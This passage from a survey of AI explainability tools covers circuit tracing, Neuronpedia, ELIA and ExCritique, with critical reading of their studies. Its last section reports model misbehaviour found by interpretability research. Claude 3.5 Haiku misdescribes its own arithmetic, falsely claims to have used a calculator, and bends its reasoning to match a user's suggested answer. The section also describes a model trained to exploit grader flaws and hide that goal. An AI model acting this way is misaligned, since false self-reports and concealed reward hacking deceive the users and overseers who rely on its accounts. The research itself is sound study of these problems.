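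Because TalkToModel answers in prewritten sentences, it cannot make up a number. A language model that describes a chart can misread it, and generated descriptions of a language model's own internals can be wrong in the same way. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a version of the Explainability Assistant for heart disease that avoids this problem. The language model chooses which functions to run and describes what it is about to do, but never receives the results. The software displays them in fixed templates, along with the functions it ran, so a user can notice if the question was misunderstood. The language model does not receive patient records either. This design prevents the language model from changing an explanation, but it does not improve a poor SHAP explanation.

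### What a chart shows that an answer does not

An answer covers only what the user asked, while a chart can reveal something the user had not thought of. With the income data that Kaur and colleagues altered, for example, the chart showed a spike at age 38 that a user would not have found by asking whether age was important.

A chart can also show variation among patients that is lost in a single number. TalkToModel reported that BMI had an average rank of 2.86 out of eight for patients over 30. BMI might rank near third for almost everyone, or first for half of them and fifth for most of the others. A chart with a dot for each patient would show the difference. When the share of patients with a diabetes prediction rises from 53.2% to 69.9%, some patients' predictions may still have changed from diabetes to no diabetes. Linked views would let the doctor select those patients and look at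 their records.

A chart only helps people who notice the pattern and question it, and most participants in that study did not. Once a doctor has noticed something odd about one age group, typing a question about that group is quicker than finding the right controls on a dashboard. TalkToModel can also list groups of patients for whom the model is often wrong, without the user naming any. But it sometimes lists very small groups, such as one with a 100% error rate that contained only two patients.

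Barbu and colleagues compared their assistant with a dashboard that used the same heart-disease model and the same kinds of explanation. The five participants, who had backgrounds in healthcare, found the assistant easier to start with and its answers more clearly tied to one patient, but they liked that the dashboard showed information about the patient and the whole model together. All three who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the assistant and the dashboard. That fits the X-ray results, although five people's preferences cannot show whether such a tool would help clinicians recognise a wrong prediction.

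## Inspecting language models: ELIA and ExCritique

A language model reads and writes text, which software splits into *tokens* (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks). The model predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. It has no short list of named inputs, such as a loan applicant's age and savings, but someone could still write a rule about tokens, such as IF the ninth token is "Dallas" THEN the predicted token is "Austin". That rule works for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", but it fails if an extra word moves "Dallas" to tenth place or if the text asks for the state's largest city. A set of rules that covered every wording would be too long for anyone to read.

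Some tools for language models instead show how strongly each token affected the output, or what happened inside the model while producing it. Others help people judge the explanations a model writes for its own answers.

### A replacement with readable parts

In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following a language model's computation from the input to a particular word in its output (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

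A language model has many layers, each containing many units called neurons. Every neuron outputs a number for each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the neurons' output. Only about a hundred of its units are active at each token, and they often correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas". These units are *internal features*, as opposed to input features like age. Training minimises

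$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_i^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where *y* is the neurons' output at layer *ℓ*, *ŷ* is the transcoder's copy of it, *a*ᵢ is the activity of internal feature *i*, *W*ᵢ contains the effects of that feature on its own and later layers, and *c* is a constant. The first part penalises poor copies and the second penalises activity. The analyst sets the balance with *λ*, as with fidelity and size in a surrogate tree.

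Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. This surrogate copies the results of every layer, not just the final output. It is therefore more constrained than RuleMatrix's rules, but it can still reach the right answer through different computations from the original model's.

For each text they study, the researchers add *error nodes*, which contain whatever the transcoder failed to copy. They also fix the replacement model's *attention*, the part that moves information between tokens, in the pattern it had in the original. These adjustments guarantee that the replacement gives the same output as the original on that text, so matching outputs are not evidence that the two models reach them in the same way.

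### From Dallas to Austin

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million internal features. Haiku correctly completes the sentence about Dallas with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

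To find out, the researchers drew an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active internal features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The line from node *s* to node *t* has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is the activity of the first node and *w* is the strength of the connection. The weights of all the lines into an internal feature add up to its total input. For a feature that makes the word "Austin" more likely, the sum might look like this, with invented numbers:

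| Source | Activity | Connection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 3.4 |

In the published graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both paths lead to features for saying "Austin". The replacement model thus works in two steps, but it also uses a shortcut, shown by direct lines from "Dallas" to "Austin".

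The graph describes the replacement, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the same features inside Haiku itself:

| Change | What Haiku did |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Named other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Continued with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Answered "Sacramento" |

For the last test, they took the "California" features from a graph of the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This is the most convincing result, because the text still contained "Dallas" but the answer, "Sacramento", matched the state the researchers had put in. A model that had only memorised the sentence would be unlikely to give that answer.

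### How often circuit tracing works

Without the adjustments for a particular text, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on a small 18-layer model, not on Haiku, using their largest transcoder for it. They included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest ones. This is far below the fidelity of RuleMatrix's rules, but those rules only had to predict one of a few classes rather than one of thousands of tokens.

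Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that Haiku's graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small part of what the model does.

The full graph for a short text can have millions of lines. The software removes the nodes and lines that matter least, typically cutting the number of nodes to a tenth while losing 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines remain. To get a diagram as simple as the one for Dallas, a researcher has to label and group features by hand, and someone else might group them differently. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes software that automates this. On questions about capitals, it found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 texts.

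The graphs also systematically omit why attention moved information from one token to another, though they show that it moved. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn that finding nothing wrong in a graph would be very weak evidence that a model is safe, since the method could easily miss the relevant computation.

Later researchers have questioned whether a replacement is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits directly on a model's own neurons. They find that the neurons can describe the model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, a related kind of substitute. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that many neurons only look unreadable. For example, one neuron that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars seemed to detect pointed shapes. According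 to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may have other roles in combination.

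### Neuronpedia

Anyone can make an attribution graph on Neuronpedia, a free, open-source website. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the service in May, along with software for generating the graphs. A user enters some text and gets a graph in the browser after a few seconds. Clicking a node shows details of the internal feature it represents, such as passages of text that activate it. The user can also group nodes, share the result as a link, and change a feature to see how the model's output changes.

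The site has become a general platform for studying language models. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists data on 8.6 million neurons in ten models and more than 36,000 attention heads (the units that make up a model's attention) in 37 models. One newer tool translates a model's internal activity into plain English. In April 2026, the site added circuit tracing with attention, announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026).

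Neuronpedia is mainly for researchers. It was initially a game in which the public described what neurons respond to. Players submitted over 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, but Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024 to serve more kinds of research. Its home page now features work by groups including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Fudan University. The page does not give a number of users. Visitors had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-2025, according to an earlier Neuronpedia post, but one person can make many. The models it hosts have openly available weights, so a hospital that rents a closed model could not use the site to trace that model's answers.

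### ELIA's three analyses

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application intended to make analyses of a language model's components accessible to developers, domain experts and policymakers. The application analyzes OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL, uses an image of each chart and a summary of the data to write an explanation in English or German.

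Eidt and Feldhus illustrate the three analyses with the text "The capital of France is". The first, token attribution, uses a heatmap with input tokens on one side and output tokens on the other. Brighter cells mark stronger influence. Users can choose among three ways of calculating this influence, including occlusion, which hides a token and measures how the output changes. In the example, "France" has the highest score. The same page lists documents from OLMo-2's training data that resemble the user's text. These are possible sources of the answer, but resemblance does not show that a document influenced it.

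The second analysis compares the text with known kinds of task. Eidt and Feldhus wrote five example prompts for each of 120 categories, such as translation into German or detecting spam. They ran OLMo-2 on the examples and averaged its internal activity at the last token of each, which gave one list of numbers *v* per category. ELIA produces a similar list *u* for the user's text and calculates

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

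which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. A three-dimensional plot shows the text as a dot near the categories it resembles. The text about France scores highly for "country capitals", but this is a poor demonstration, because the same sentence is one of the examples that define the category. It has been compared with an average that already includes it.

The third analysis is circuit tracing, which uses a transcoder much smaller than Anthropic's. It has 512 features per layer, or about 16,000 across OLMo-2's 32 layers. Qwen2.5-VL labels each feature from the tokens that activate it most. For the text about France, the graph has features for "country capitals" in layer 4, "country-related terms" in layer 10 and "country names" in layer 31.

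Eidt and Feldhus say that this progression explains how the model generates its answer. But the labels they report would fit a question about Spain or Japan equally well. None resembles the "Texas" and "Austin" features in Haiku's graph, so the labels show that the model is processing a question about a country but not how it gets to Paris. There is some causal support for the graph, because removing the features and paths identified in it changed the probability of OLMo-2's output substantially more than removing random ones.

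### Checking the written explanations

ELIA also checks the text that Qwen2.5-VL writes. The model first splits its explanation into separate statements. Ordinary code then compares statements about numbers with the data, while Qwen2.5-VL itself judges vaguer ones, under fixed instructions. Adding up the published results for each page gives these totals:

| Analysis | Statements accepted | Share |
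|---|---|---|
| Token attribution | 181 of 204 | 89% |
| Kinds of task | 150 of 155 | 97% |
| Circuit tracing | 297 of 308 | 96% |

A statement may be accepted because it fits the chart, even if the chart describes the model badly. The check is also weak on vague statements. One explanation included the statement that high activity in the late layers suggested the model was confident in its answer. Qwen2.5-VL accepted this on the grounds that late layers combine information to produce the output. That is a general belief about language models, and it would apply equally to an answer the model was unsure about. ELIA could have checked the statement by looking up the probability that OLMo-2 gave to "Paris".

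### A test with 18 students

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. The students spent about an hour with it and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of the three pages. Novices got 95% right on average, those with intermediate experience 98%, and experts 100%.

The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the system reduced barriers to comprehension across experience levels. The sample is too small to support that. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation is

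$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.30)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{18-3}}\right)\approx-0.19\ \text{to}\ 0.67$$

The result is therefore compatible with both no relationship and a strong one. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of 18 people would find it significant only about 22% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 85 people.

The questions were also too easy to distinguish novices from experts, whose scores differed by less than half a question out of nine. A harder test might have widened the gap. No group used ELIA without the written explanations, so the students might have done as well with the charts alone. Eidt and Feldhus also report that the students often relied on the person running the session for context. Testing computer science students also doesn't show whether a policymaker would understand the charts.

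The students' ratings are more useful for improving the design. They rated the pages on kinds of task and circuit tracing significantly higher than the one on token attribution, whose heatmap many found confusing. They praised the three-dimensional plot, but the main circuit graph often overwhelmed them. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that people prefer interactive displays to static ones, but the heatmap was interactive too, and no student saw the same analysis in both forms. The students may have found a dot near a named group easier to read than a grid of tokens.

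### Scoring explanations in bulk: ExCritique

ELIA explains one output at a time, but a developer judging the quality of a model's explanations may have thousands to read. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) presents a visual tool for this task. The tool is for *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text, and handles multiple-choice questions about pictures.

Hossain and colleagues first interviewed five research scientists at large technology companies, two professors and two PhD students. Three had not evaluated explanations and drew on similar work, such as judging translations. All nine said automatic scores were becoming a popular way to judge explanations and similar text. The people from industry used them almost by default because they had no time for human ratings. But several interviewees found the scores hard to interpret. One said teams usually read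 a sample of the outputs, which was "not very satisfactory". Others wanted to see how the scores were distributed before choosing examples.

ExCritique shows three scores, each from 0 to 1:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | The share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms |
| Contrastiveness | How strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the other options |
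| Concept attribution | The share of relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions |

In one example, the question is about the relationship between a cow and a sheep that are grazing. The model chose "symbiotic", but the correct answer was "competitive". Its explanation mentioned both animals, so its concept attribution was a perfect 1. The second model confirmed only a third of its claims, for a visual fidelity of 0.33. To calculate contrastiveness, the software hides the answer words in the explanation and estimates how well the rest supports each option. It gave 0.915 to "symbiotic" and 0.995 to "competitive". The other options must have been close to zero, because the score was

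$$\frac{0.915}{0.915+0.995}\approx0.479$$

The explanation therefore supported the correct answer slightly better than the one the model gave.

Each score can be misleading. An explanation can get full concept attribution just by naming the animals, without describing their relationship. Visual fidelity penalises common knowledge, such as that grazing animals compete for grass, because it isn't visible in the picture. In another example, the model said that a black shirt was white, and contrastiveness was almost zero. The explanation was bad, but hiding the colour words would have removed the main evidence from a good explanation too.

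A high score can also accompany a wrong answer. In one example, the task was to identify which of two solutions had the higher concentration of green particles. The model answered that they were equal, although one contained more particles in the same volume. Contrastiveness was 1 because the explanation fully supported the wrong answer.

The display starts with a histogram of each score and a map that shows each question as a dot, with similar questions close together. Users can drag across the histograms to select ranges, or limit the map to wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues used these filters to find the question about particles, narrowing the data to 11 wrong answers with high contrastiveness and middling values on the other scores. Clicking on a dot shows the image, the explanation and the steps behind each score.

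### Comparison with a spreadsheet

Sixteen people with machine learning experience, 12 of them PhD students, compared ExCritique with a simpler tool laid out like a spreadsheet. Both tools showed the overall distributions and the same explanations, scores and evidence, but the simpler one only let people sort columns and open examples. Each participant had ten minutes with each tool, on different data, to find as many faulty explanations or questionable scores as possible. Half of them used ExCritique first, and neutral labels hid which tool the researchers had designed.

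| Measure | ExCritique | Spreadsheet | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples opened | 6.25 | 5.56 | 0.31 |
| Possible problems reported | 2.44 | 1.69 | 0.04 |
| "Understood explanation quality" (median, 1–7) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.015 |
| "Understood how well the scores work" (median, 1–7) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.011 |

In total, participants found 39 problems in 100 examples with ExCritique and 27 in 89 with the spreadsheet. The tool seems to have helped people choose better examples rather than read more of them. One participant could find an unusual combination of scores "with two clicks" in ExCritique, whereas the spreadsheet required tedious scrolling.

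The gain is small and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 1.47 problems per person. Nobody checked whether the reported problems were real, so mistaken objections to good explanations also counted. The two differences in self-rated understanding come from a set of five questions, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for testing five questions. Ratings of efficiency, transparency and trust did not differ significantly. Participants found the spreadsheet slightly easier to use (72.5 out of 100 for usability, against 69.7), and both tools required about the same effort.

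Hossain and colleagues expect the advantage to grow as people get used to the tool. That is plausible, since several participants needed time to understand the scores, but testing it would take a longer study. Even so, this experiment isolates the effect of interaction better than most in the field, because the spreadsheet contained the same information as the tool. Participants also questioned the scores themselves, an outcome that other evaluations of explanations seldom include. They found concepts that had nothing to do with the question, and cases where hiding the answer words left nothing to judge.

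### Why a model's account can differ from its computation

None of ExCritique's three scores measures whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. In the study, the vision-language model chose an answer before the software asked it to explain that answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice. The explanation might still describe the model's reasons correctly, but the model could also have written a plausible justification for any answer it was given. An explanation could therefore get full marks on all three scores and be wrong about the reasons.

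For example, Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorised table to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, so the last digit changed but the rough size of the sum did not.

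Haiku, when asked how it got the answer, described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph contained no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. Training rewarded any internal process that produced correct sums, while the explanations imitate those people wrote in the training data. The model may have no access to the process it used.

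Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more likely to be accurate, because the answer can depend on it, but it can also be misleading. When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it calculating the root of 64, as it had written in its steps. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot work out directly. Without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. When the user claimed to have got 4 as the final answer, Haiku worked backwards. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

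Some models have also learned not to mention some of their reasons. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in an automatic grader and to conceal this. An internal feature for those flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of 100 similar texts without the conversation format. The grader gave higher scores, for example, to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers already knew about the hidden goal, so the experiment does not show that they would have found it otherwise.

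An auditor without access to a model's internals can still test its explanations by changing the input. Lindsey and colleagues did this by varying the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Haiku's written steps changed each time to reach the new suggestion. In the square root problem, Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.
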